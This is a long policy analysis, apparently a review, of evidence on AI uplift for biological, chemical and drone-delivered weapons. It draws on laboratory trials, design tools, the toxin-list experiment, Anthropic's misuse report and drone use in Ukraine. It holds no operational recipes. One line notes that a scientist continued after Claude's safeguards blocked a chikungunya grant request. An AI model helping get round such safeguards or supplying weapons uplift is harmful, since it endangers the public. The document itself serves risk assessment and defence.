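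Hong and colleagues also tracked how far people got in the tasks they never finished. They divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17.) But the steps are not independent evidence, since anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. In a fairer analysis, which models each person's furthest step, the probability that AI users tended to get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

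After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one analysis. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (somewhat less likely) to 2.62 (more than twice as likely). Under their model, the probability that AI helps is about 85%. This is decent evidence of a modest benefit, but it carries less weight than the main comparison, which the researchers had fixed in advance.

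### Only nine people finished

The main comparison depends on the nine people who finished. If two more members of the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead, by 7.8% to 6.6%. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

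Pilot runs had led the researchers to expect many more successes, with 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group completing the core tasks. A trial with about 75 people in each group would almost certainly detect a difference that large, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than the pilots had suggested. The forecasters and experts surveyed by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also expected AI to help more than it did.

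A trial can easily miss a real effect when few participants succeed. Hong and colleagues calculate that theirs had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%. Five people in the internet group finished, so 13 in the AI group would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant. The trial is good evidence against the very large effect that many experts had predicted, but it cannot rule out a moderate one, which could matter in a population of millions.

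The results also give a rare example of how success rates combine across steps. In the internet group, 6.6% of people finished all three core tasks. That is above the roughly 1.2% obtained by multiplying the three success rates, but below the 12% success rate for the hardest task. In the AI group, 5.2% finished all three, which also falls between the product, about 2%, and the lowest success rate, 16%. People who could do one core task were therefore more likely to manage the others. This is partly because the rules let people attempt virus production only after they had kept cells alive, but the rules do not fully explain it. For would-be attackers, multiplying the success rates would underestimate the most able beginners' chances of completing every step and overestimate everyone else's.

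The only other public bench study of any detail had the opposite problem, because its task was too easy. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless precursor of insulin. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the three-day procedure, as did one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. A chemical test confirmed the product for three people in the AI group and two in the other.

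If AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap that large in AI's favour would still turn up about one time in four. The staff also gave hints to anyone who was stuck, which probably shrank the gap on the second attempt. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* therefore claims only that the result is consistent with uplift. It recommends tasks that very few people can complete without AI, so that there is room for an effect to show. The later trial shows the risk in that advice, because a task that nearly everyone fails even with AI also hides an effect. Recording each step separately, which the Los Alamos team also recommends, partly solves this problem.

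### Much larger gains on a screen

Novices gained far more from AI at a computer than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 beginners on eight sets of biology problems relevant to weapons risk. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 could program, and typically did one long task each, either with AI or without it. They had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Many of the models were the same ones that participants in the laboratory trial used that year.

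With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Experts had attempted four of the problem sets without AI, with 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices with AI outscored them on three. The accuracy interval lies just above the one for the pooled laboratory estimate, which has an upper limit of 2.62. The studies measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is probably not due to chance alone.

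The gap between the two results is smaller than the ratios suggest, though. According to *Novice Uplift?*, a sceptical blog commentary, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, or about 12 more correct answers per hundred. In the laboratory trial, success at cell culture rose from 55.3% to 68.8%, or 13 to 14 more successes per hundred, yet the ratio is only 1.25. The same gain gives a larger ratio when the starting point is low. But the harder laboratory tasks also started low, and AI did not quadruple success at any of them.

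The computer study also had looser controls. Participants knew whether they were supposed to use AI, and the researchers could not rule out that some in the comparison group secretly used it. A few participants found questions and answers from two of the public tests online. Neither problem looks big enough to produce a fourfold difference, and secret AI use would have made the gain look smaller.

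### Is tacit knowledge the reason?

Tacit knowledge is the obvious explanation for the gap, because bench work requires it and written questions cannot test it. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone avoid contamination or judge whether cells look healthy teaches more than reading about it. In a pilot of the Los Alamos study, a model that could see and talk kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot by a bench-trained biologist, takes this as a sign that skill is often the bottleneck in biology.

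But the results by task do not fit this explanation. AI helped most with cell culture, which depends heavily on feel and judgement by eye. The AI group did slightly worse on just one task, cloning, which includes a good deal of work that anyone could do at a desk.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* explains part of this through a later analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked on it with colleagues from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that writes several of the tests AI developers use. It examines the step in the cloning task where participants had to decide which materials to combine and how, a decision that takes no manual skill. In the trial's original count, 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials but only 12 of them completed the task, so the manual work looked like the main obstacle.

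Many of the 56, however, had requested both right and wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones. According to the laboratory notebooks, only 29 people used an approach that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count. The models had often given bad advice about which materials to use, a choice that requires no manual skill.

The 41% probably overestimates what beginners in general could do at the bench, because the people who chose correctly may well have been the more capable ones. If the models had correctly advised all 60 people who requested any materials, and all 60 had then done as well at the bench as the 29, about 25 of the 77 would have finished the task instead of 12. That figure is optimistic and covers a single task, but it is relevant to what future models might change, because developers can correct wrong advice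 by building better models. It is much less clear that better models could provide practice at the bench.

Novices are also less likely than experts to notice a wrong answer or to know what to ask next. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. In the laboratory, participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to look at. Between the second week and the last, the AI users came to rate its help lower, while the people without AI became more confident that it would have helped them.

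Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object to the term “tacit knowledge” because it lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn to handle liquids or keep a sample clean in days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Learning to spot familiar problems such as contamination takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only the basic skills, so biosecurity professionals shouldn't count on inexperience to prevent misuse. Their evidence includes the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, a yearly competition in engineering living organisms.

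The trial partly supports their view. More than half of the internet-only group kept human cells alive through three generations without a teacher, although Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be hard because it relies on tacit skill. But only 12% of that group produced the virus in the same eight weeks, even though it is fairly forgiving to make. Students in a competition also have help from mentors and each other, which a lone attacker would not. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history of weapons programmes concerns harder work, since the Soviet and American scientists already had the basic skills and still struggled for years. How reassuring that history is depends on how demanding the work for an attack is, which no study with harmless stand-ins can measure.

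### Newer models, and a small planning trial

The models in both laboratory studies are well over a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that set participants back most, and that they cope better with badly written questions. They think a repeat of the trial could find more uplift. Participants in 2025 also used ordinary chatbots. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, explains that software that lets a model plan and use other tools can make it more capable than it is alone. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

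Tests of the models alone have also advanced. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an American developer's first open-weight model, compares 13 open-weight models on practical questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. All scored between 48% and 61%, while the median for expert biologists, on questions matched to their specialities, was below 31%. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces 100 tasks in reading raw experimental data. These tasks are much closer to daily laboratory work than exam questions are. But neither test involves a person working in a laboratory, and the 2025 trial showed that such scores poorly predict how well a person will do that work.

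Reflection ran a small trial with people, but it covered only planning. Twenty novices with no scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam, Reflection's own model, and ten used Kimi K3, a competing open-weight model. An expert scored each plan against 14 criteria. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi group averaged 6.6, but nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi scored zero. One person with Kimi scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

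The trial compared Beam with a model that people can already download, to see whether Beam would add risk. That comparison suits the question, but ten people in each group can settle very little. The trial did not measure uplift, because it had no group without AI, yet Reflection also concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The participants who scored zero with AI cannot have gained much from it. But one person scored 56, and the worry about novices has always been that a few out of very many might succeed. Without a group that had no AI, nobody can tell whether that score came from the model or from an unusually able participant. Refusals may also have lowered some of the scores, because Beam declined about 65% of high-risk biology requests in a separate test, far more than most of the models it was compared with.

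A search in early December 2026 found no published laboratory trial that used late-2026 models. Reflection reports it is in the early stages of running its own trial.

Such trials are scarce partly because they are slow. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year to run, according to an account published by the evaluation organisation METR. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were still at work, and a company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Money was less of an obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range for building leading biology question sets. The account suggests running a trial roughly every six months, separately from any particular release, and using the results to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted.

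Trials like this one may overstate or understate the help that AI gives in real life. Participants were slow to learn how to use the models, and 156 hours is not long for someone with a serious purpose. On the other hand, they had a fully equipped laboratory, had no need for secrecy, and were paid to attend. They did not have to buy or set up anything, or combine the tasks into one project.

None of these studies measured delivery. Both laboratory studies ended when a participant handed over a harmless sample. The 2024 planning studies covered biological attacks as a whole, including release, but graders marked only written answers. The modest gains in the laboratory cannot show that AI helps more with production than with delivery, because there is no delivery result to compare them with.

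The trial also tested only novices. METR expects it to be substantially harder to study whether AI helps teams of experts devise new weapons. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define in research that nobody has done before than in a procedure with a known result.

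## What does AI add for trained scientists and states?

The novices in the laboratory trials did not design anything, strictly speaking, because the organisers had already decided what they should make. Trained scientists and states, by contrast, might want to make something new. They can use specialised software that most beginners could not operate, and they have laboratories to test the designs it produces.

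### From a proposed molecule to a working one

A genome language model is a biological design tool that developers train on millions of genomes, much as they train a chatbot on text. The model learns patterns that evolution has preserved. It can estimate whether a change would disrupt a sequence, and can also write new sequences that look natural.

Protein models do similar work on a smaller scale. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. Before 2020, finding the shape of a single protein could take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Other models propose proteins that do not exist in nature. ESM3 proposed one that glowed in the laboratory, even though it shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known glowing protein.

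Chemical generators propose small molecules, such as possible drugs, and score each one by how likely it is to have a chosen effect, like blocking a particular protein.

All these tools produce a file on a computer. Somebody still has to find a way to make the molecule, and there may not be a practical one. The product then has to stay stable and do in a living body what the model predicted. A weapon also requires enough of the product and a means of delivering it.

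*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* distinguishes designing a working protein from writing a genome-length sequence. Making a living organism from that sequence is harder still, and making a dangerous one is a further step. The review reports no known published study, as of September 2026, in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested.

Design tools are fairly easy to get but harder to use. The review cites an assessment of 57 leading biological tools, in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database and understood little of the results.

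That barrier is falling because general-purpose models can increasingly run the specialised tools for users. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer to expect this change over the next few years. The September review already includes a case in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, independently designed new proteins that attached to their intended targets in laboratory tests.

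### A list of 40,000 compounds

In 2020 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, received an invitation to speak at a Swiss conference about how people might misuse its kind of software. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, had the company's program search for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In less than six hours it listed 40,000, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The list included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many molecules that appeared to be new. The program predicted that many of the new ones would be more toxic than VX.

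The researchers did not make or test any of the compounds, and they chose not to narrow down the list by computer either. The exercise showed only that the software would produce such a list, although King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a statement from a co-author's university, describes it as a thought experiment that became a "computational proof". The appearance of VX on the list is only weak evidence that the predictions were sensible, because the researchers had asked for molecules similar to it.

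Audrey Kurth Cronin objected the same year, in *Biology's Tectonic Shifts and Novel Risks* (CTC Sentinel), that such a list is a long way from a weapon. Cronin pointed out that drug companies use the same method and find few compounds worth producing out of millions. The comparison probably exaggerates the difficulty, because a drug has to help patients without harming them and a poison does not. Still, the exercise did not show whether any of the new compounds would work.

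Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar point to Scientific American, citing past weapons programmes in which what seemed possible in theory repeatedly proved impossible in practice. Elana Fertig, a computational biologist then at Johns Hopkins University, thought a quick supply of candidates could still speed up the work.

Using AI to design new toxins would help only someone who was short of candidates. Lalitha Sundaram, who studies biological risk at the University of Cambridge, notes that plenty of toxins are already well known. A state laboratory could still use new ones, because it has chemists who can try to make them and facilities for testing them.

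### Viruses that infect only bacteria

In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used AI to design viruses from a natural template, ΦX174, which has 11 genes and infects the bacterium E. coli. Their models generated thousands of candidate genomes. The team synthesised and tested nearly 300 of them and obtained 16 working viruses. Bergen, in CTC Sentinel, takes this work to show that AI can now make entirely new viruses, but the paper supports a narrower claim because the team started from a natural virus.

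This was an advance on earlier work, which had mostly designed single genes or small groups of genes. A whole genome is harder to design because one wrong letter can be enough to stop it from working. The 16 viruses differ from every known natural one, and some grow about as well as their natural relatives. When some of the bacteria had become resistant to ΦX174, a mixture of the designed viruses quickly overcame the resistance, while a mixture of similar natural viruses could not. This result is promising for treating infections with such viruses.

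It is much less clear what the result implies for human disease. ΦX174 is one of the most thoroughly studied viruses in biology, and the new viruses resemble it. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, later work found that the models' viable genomes lie within a narrow evolutionary neighbourhood of known ones. (The review adds that this does not remove the safety concern, since a close relative of something dangerous may be dangerous too.)

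About 95% of the genomes that King and colleagues synthesised did not work. They could tolerate so many failures because viruses of this kind are safe and easy to test. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether a new virus would spread among people. Sundaram argues that developing a biological weapon always requires repeated physical testing, however good the design software is. If that is right, design tools are most useful to organisations that can already test many designs, and these are mainly states.

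The US National Academies assessed the same tools for the Department of Defense in March 2025. According to Sundaram's summary, they judged that current or near-term AI tools could help design toxins and other single molecules. They thought the tools of the time could not modify a pathogen to make it more harmful or create a new virus, and they knew of no datasets that could train a model to do so.

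Six months later the Stanford team released its first results in a preprint, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. The Academies' judgement about new viruses is therefore out of date for at least one small virus that infects bacteria, but no published work has overturned it for viruses that infect people.

### Five cases from Anthropic

AI companies hold most of the evidence of what trained scientists do with general-purpose AI, so little of it is public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had published evidence of this kind before.

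The users were working scientists, some with links to state programmes or a military institute. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

| Subject of the research | What Claude helped with |
|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Editing research documents, after safeguards had blocked requests for help with a grant application |
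| Avian influenza | Study planning, data analysis and writing over several weeks, which Anthropic describes as mainly clerical help |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | A complete draft of a grant application, in about an hour |
| Venom toxins | A catalogue of toxins and software for designing variants, with medical uses as the stated aim |
| Various toxins, for a national research programme | Redesigning toxins by computer and writing progress reports |

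All of this research is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge could serve medicine or weapons. For example, studies of how avian influenza adapts to mammals can help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but can also help someone create a dangerous strain.

How much the AI helped varied with the model as well as the project. In the influenza case, the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judges that the uplift was limited. Opus 5, a much stronger model, wrote the orthopoxvirus application and supplied its central hypothesis and research plan.

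Producing a full research plan in an hour is impressive, but the added risk is hard to judge. Scientists at a laboratory that already works with these viruses could presumably have written the application themselves, so they may have gained mostly time. Anthropic had no comparison group, and it selected these cases because they were notable. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic takes the five cases as evidence that institutions of concern are doing significant dual-use research and want American models for it, not as evidence of an imminent threat that Claude has increased.

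The missing evidence of intent is hard to interpret. Anthropic says that the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science because nobody told them otherwise. A scientist can therefore contribute to a weapon without meaning to. A project that worries an outside investigator may also be exactly what the scientist says it is.

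None of the five cases involved delivering an agent. This is weak evidence about where AI helps most, because people whose research is legitimate, or has to look legitimate, have little reason to ask a chatbot about delivery.

Anthropic has also become less confident that its models can't meaningfully help experts. Its tests showed that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models. Its tests no longer rule out such help, but it has not shown that the models provide it.

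### Experts or novices?

Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices, even if both had AI. Cronin argued similarly in 2022 that sources such as trained insiders and state-sponsored proxies posed a greater threat than terrorists using known agents.

Experts gain more from AI mainly because they already have the laboratories and tacit knowledge that AI has trouble supplying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI doubles everyone's chance of forming a sound plan from 40% to 80%. An expert who can carry out a sound plan half the time sees their overall chance of success rise from 20% to 40%. A novice who can carry it out 2% of the time goes from 0.8% to 1.6%. Although both chances double, the expert gains 20 percentage points and the novice less than one.

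Experts may also benefit more than novices from the same model. Google and Anthropic have both had specialists try to get help with biological threats from their models. According to Transformer's summary of these exercises, the models generally made experts faster but confused novices, partly by agreeing with them too readily. If that pattern holds, models will become useful to experts before beginners, and a developer that tests only beginners will detect the risk late.

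The usual view is that experts need AI least. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that specialists will gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, but little basic competence that they lacked. It suggests that people from neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The head of Aum's biological programme, for example, was a virologist trying to work with bacteria.

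Specialists may gain more from AI than the reply implies. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas. Such scores are a poor guide to practical laboratory work, however.

The reply also points out that experts are few and hardly any want to kill people. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

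In Righetti's scenario with AI coaching, about 67 people with bachelor's degrees gain the ability to make a virus for every one with a doctorate. If both groups are equally likely to try, the average attempt by an expert would have to cause 67 times as much expected harm for the two groups to add the same risk. But the scenario assumes that AI raises the share of bachelor's graduates who can make a virus by ten percentage points. If AI raised that share by only one point and helped the experts as much as before, the ratio would fall to about seven.

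An expert's attempt could plausibly be seven times as harmful as a beginner's, since experts are more likely to finish and can attempt more dangerous things. A factor of 67 is harder to defend, except perhaps for a pandemic. As long as models help beginners only a little with lab work, the help they give experts is probably the larger concern. A system that could coach a beginner through the work would change that, so the disagreement is partly about which AI systems people have in mind.

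Counting people is a poor way to measure what AI adds for states, which can hire the experts they need. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that states will gain less than others in relative terms because they are already capable. It adds that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialist staff, private data and automated laboratories.

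The Soviet programme is a reason for caution about that argument. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, its staff and money did not make up for its secrecy and poor organisation. Better design software would not have fixed those problems, though it might have reduced the number of failed experiments.

A commentary in TIME argues that AI companies focus too much on the lone terrorist with a virus and too little on states and organised groups. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026), a RAND research agenda, likewise warns that AI could give both states and non-state groups more sophisticated weapons. A state might still not use them, since it has to consider retaliation in a way that a doomsday cult may not.

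### Could a better agent make delivery matter less?

Better design could in principle replace delivery, most of all if the agent were contagious. However, the National Academies' assessment suggests that AI is most useful for designing the agents that depend most on delivery. The National Academies thought AI tools could already help design toxins, which do not spread by themselves, but not new or modified pathogens, some of which do.

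Expert opinion had changed little by early 2026. Transformer reports that experts doubted whether even the world's best virologists could create a custom pandemic pathogen with the AI models then available. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, did not know how far off that capability was and found the uncertainty very worrying. The worst case in the article combines such a pathogen with an attacker who has a reliable plan for deploying it.

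Published policy analysis does not go much further. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that the operational side of biological weapons is less well understood than the laboratory side, which most AI evaluations test. Without a good estimate of how much delivery limits attackers today, nobody can say how much difference a better biological agent would make.

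## What does drone warfare show about autonomous delivery?

Nobody can run a realistic trial of releasing a chemical or biological agent among people, but the war in Ukraine has produced several years of evidence on delivering explosives by drone. Both armies have begun to automate parts of these flights.

### Most of the casualties, and mostly misses

Drones now cause most of the casualties in the war in Ukraine, though the share is uncertain. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations, estimates that it rose from under 10% in 2022 to 70–80% in 2025. The only source cited for this estimate is an interview with a captain who commands a drone platoon. News outlets have repeated the figure, including The Star in *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), which can make it look better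 established than it is.

Other estimates are similar. Latvian intelligence also puts drones' share of deaths and injuries on both sides at 70–80%, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). Forces News' *Drone kills* cites British defence ministry figures of up to 80% for Russian casualties. A Ukrainian medical commander gave a lower figure of more than 50% of injuries in The Economist's *Engines of war*, up from 25% at the end of 2023. That figure excludes deaths and may describe an earlier stage of the war.

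Most drones nevertheless miss their targets. The typical weapon is a small first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers using live video from its camera. The Economist cites an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, that 60–80% of Ukraine's FPV drones fail to reach their targets, depending on the pilot's skill and the target's location. Most of those that arrive fail to destroy armoured vehicles, although they are effective at wounding infantry.

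Long-range drones do even worse against strong defences. About one in ten Ukrainian drones gets through to a well-defended Russian site, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, a summary of another RUSI study. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation reports that Ukraine's interception rate for Russian long-range drones fell from 98% in February 2025 to as low as 80% that October, so the share getting through rose from 2% to as much as 20%.

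A weapon that usually fails can still cause most of the casualties if it is cheap enough to use in large numbers. FPV drones often cost only a few hundred dollars. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, estimates that Russia made about two million of them in 2025 and Ukraine made nearly three million. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukraine's output at 4.5 million a year. In the formula for expected harm, N × P × h, these drones have a low chance of success (P) and do little harm per success (h), but the number of attempts (N) is very large.

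### How much does a person still do?

People still fly most of these drones. Kostiuk and colleagues found that human operators keep control of lethal decisions, while software does narrower jobs such as recognising a target, correcting the route or guiding the last part of the flight.

Jamming has been the main reason for adopting that software. When Ukrainian troops began scouting with ordinary commercial drones in 2022, Russia responded with truck-mounted equipment that disrupted the drones' radio links. Over the next year, jammers became small enough for a soldier to carry. In 2024 both sides turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without radio. Onboard AI, which became important in 2025, also counters jamming by letting a drone continue when it loses contact with its pilot.

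AI that works through jamming is a large improvement over radio control. It is a smaller improvement over cable guidance, which already resists jamming and keeps a human pilot, though the cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to control. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, even simple aiming and navigation software raised hit rates against moving vehicles and dug-in positions compared with manual flight. This is evidence that AI helps with delivery, but they do not say how much hit rates rose.

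Some drones, such as Russia's V2U, already patrol the front and find and attack targets by themselves. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military analyst, estimated in 2025 that Russia was launching 50 V2Us a day (*Terrorists are adapting to new drone technology. Australia must follow*, The Strategist, Australian Strategic Policy Institute, 2025). At that rate, Russia would launch about 18,000 a year, roughly 1% of the number of FPV drones it made in 2025. On these figures, autonomous attack was still a small part of the war that year.

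Kostiuk and colleagues call AI a "game-changer" but also describe it as mainly an aid to human operators. The first description is largely a forecast. They expect the advantage to go to whichever side first uses AI on a mass scale. For now, they judge small teams of people and machines more workable than autonomous swarms, because communications and reliability are not good enough for swarms.

### Many deaths over years, or many at once

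The casualty figures from Ukraine are enormous, but they are the total from a very large number of separate strikes. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drones Hit Over 800,000 Russian Military Targets* (2026) reports the Ukrainian government's count of more than 800,000 targets hit and an estimated 167,000 Russian casualties in roughly the first half of 2026. That is about one casualty for every five targets. Many of the targets were presumably equipment or buildings, and a government at war has reasons to overcount, but no plausible correction would make the typical strike a mass-casualty attack.

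Civilian figures show the same pattern. Short-range drones killed 418 civilians and injured 2,437 in Ukraine between January and June 2026, according to UN figures in Dengi.ua's *Drone and Missile Attacks* (2026). Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway injured more than twice as many people in one morning, though it killed far fewer. Reader Supported News' *Ukrainian Civilian Casualties Rose by 26% in 2025, Researchers Say* gives an average of 4.8 civilians killed or injured per incident in 2025, but this average is not specific to drones.

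These numbers might understate what drones could do elsewhere, because people in Ukraine have adapted to them. Kostiuk and colleagues report that soldiers now move in groups of two or three to avoid being a worthwhile target, and that overhead cover has become vital. An unprepared crowd would be neither spread out nor under cover. But harming thousands of people in a single attack would require many drones working at once, and there is little evidence of that from the war. The Economist notes that swarm attacks are difficult with radio-controlled drones because their signals tend to interfere with one another.

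Human control has not reliably protected civilians either. An FPV pilot can see whom the drone is about to hit, yet the Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian pilots have struck obvious civilians so often that people call this a "human safari". Replacing pilots with software would remove a possible restraint, but that restraint had already failed in these cases.

### Tear gas dropped by drone

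Drones in Ukraine have also delivered chemical agents, though mostly weak ones. In February 2025 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2025) confirmed the presence of CS, a common tear gas, in connection with three incidents in October 2024. The treaty it oversees, the Chemical Weapons Convention, forbids using tear gas as a method of warfare. The OPCW's report did not identify who had used the gas (Arms Control Association, *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*).

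Another report that June, OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), covered an incident from February 2025. Two independent laboratories found CS or related chemicals in two grenades and in the soil and plants beside them. They also found very low levels of CS on the remains of an FPV drone. Soil about 15 metres from one of the grenades contained traces too, so the CS on the drone does not by itself show what the drone had carried.

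In November 2026 Ukraine circulated its own investigation of a September 2024 incident in which, it says, a Russian drone dropped a tear gas grenade into a trench. The investigation is the first to link the gas to Russia's military, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). The OPCW helped with the investigation and confirmed that samples from the scene contained the tear gas CS. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the OPCW also judged that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards. Russia's envoy said the investigation relied on a fabricated social media post.

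The attribution therefore comes from Ukraine, while the OPCW supports the chemical findings and the handling of the samples. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia* (2026) reports that officials from 34 countries and the European Union called for an end to the use of such agents and for the OPCW to identify those responsible through its own procedures. Russia denies using banned munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them.

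Dutch and German intelligence agencies have made broader claims than the OPCW. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2025) states that Russia also uses chloropicrin, a choking agent that can kill at high concentrations in enclosed spaces. According to The Star's *Russian use of chemical weapons against Ukraine 'widespread', Dutch defence minister says* (2025), the head of Dutch military intelligence said the agency had observed this itself, but Reuters could not independently verify that either side had used banned chemicals.

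Ukraine had counted more than 9,000 chemical incidents by July 2025. The count rose to more than 12,500 by March 2026, according to a statement by Ukraine's delegation to the OPCW (2026), and to about 14,000 by that November. Troops needed medical attention in 3,000 of the incidents. These totals cover all chemical munitions, including any not delivered by drone.

By July 2025 Ukraine had attributed at least three deaths directly to the chemicals, about one for every 3,000 incidents it had counted. It attributed many more deaths to them indirectly, because the chemicals drove troops out of cover, where conventional weapons killed them. Like the chlorine bombings in Iraq, these attacks provide little evidence about what a more lethal agent would do. They show that an army can repeatedly deliver an irritant with piloted drones, without AI, and cause few direct deaths.

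### Armed groups and domestic plots

Armed groups had drones long before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. *The ungoverned sky*, a policy brief for Australia's Lowy Institute (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), traces the practice to Lebanon's Hezbollah, which flew Iranian-made surveillance drones over Israel as early as 2004. The Islamic State adapted consumer drones for scouting and bombing. The Houthis in Yemen built a long-range drone programme with Iranian help, and Hamas used modified commercial drones alongside its ground assault on Israel in October 2023. In Syria, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham made its own drones and used them in the offensive that overthrew the Assad government in December 2024.

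The strongest of these programmes had a state sponsor, territory or both. Paterson and Khalil also credit them with real military effects, which no one can claim for the Islamic State's mustard gas. But the drones mostly supported larger operations, and the groups used little or no AI.

There is much less evidence from outside war zones. Paterson and Khalil report a sharp rise in violent plots involving drones over the past five years, though they list cases rather than give a yearly count. In 2024 American authorities stopped two plots, against a parade in Phoenix and a power station in Nashville. In 2025 police foiled one against Belgian politicians and arrested seven people in Queensland, Australia, in connection with another. Attackers used drones to try to assassinate Venezuela's president in 2018 and Iraq's prime minister in 2021, but both survived. In the deadliest attack on their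 list, the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, the attacker used a drone only to observe the targets beforehand.

None of the domestic cases was a mass-casualty drone attack. When suspects are arrested early, as in the ricin plots, we can't tell whether their plan would have worked.

Paterson and Khalil expect domestic extremists to borrow ideas from Ukraine but not to match an army's capabilities. They judge that AI lowers the skill a pilot needs, by helping with navigation and recognising objects, but that developing autonomous navigation takes advanced coding, places to test it and specialist knowledge. These judgements are consistent because using a finished product is easier than building one. The barrier to autonomy will fall if companies sell ordinary drones with the necessary functions, or if general-purpose AI models can supply the specialist skill.

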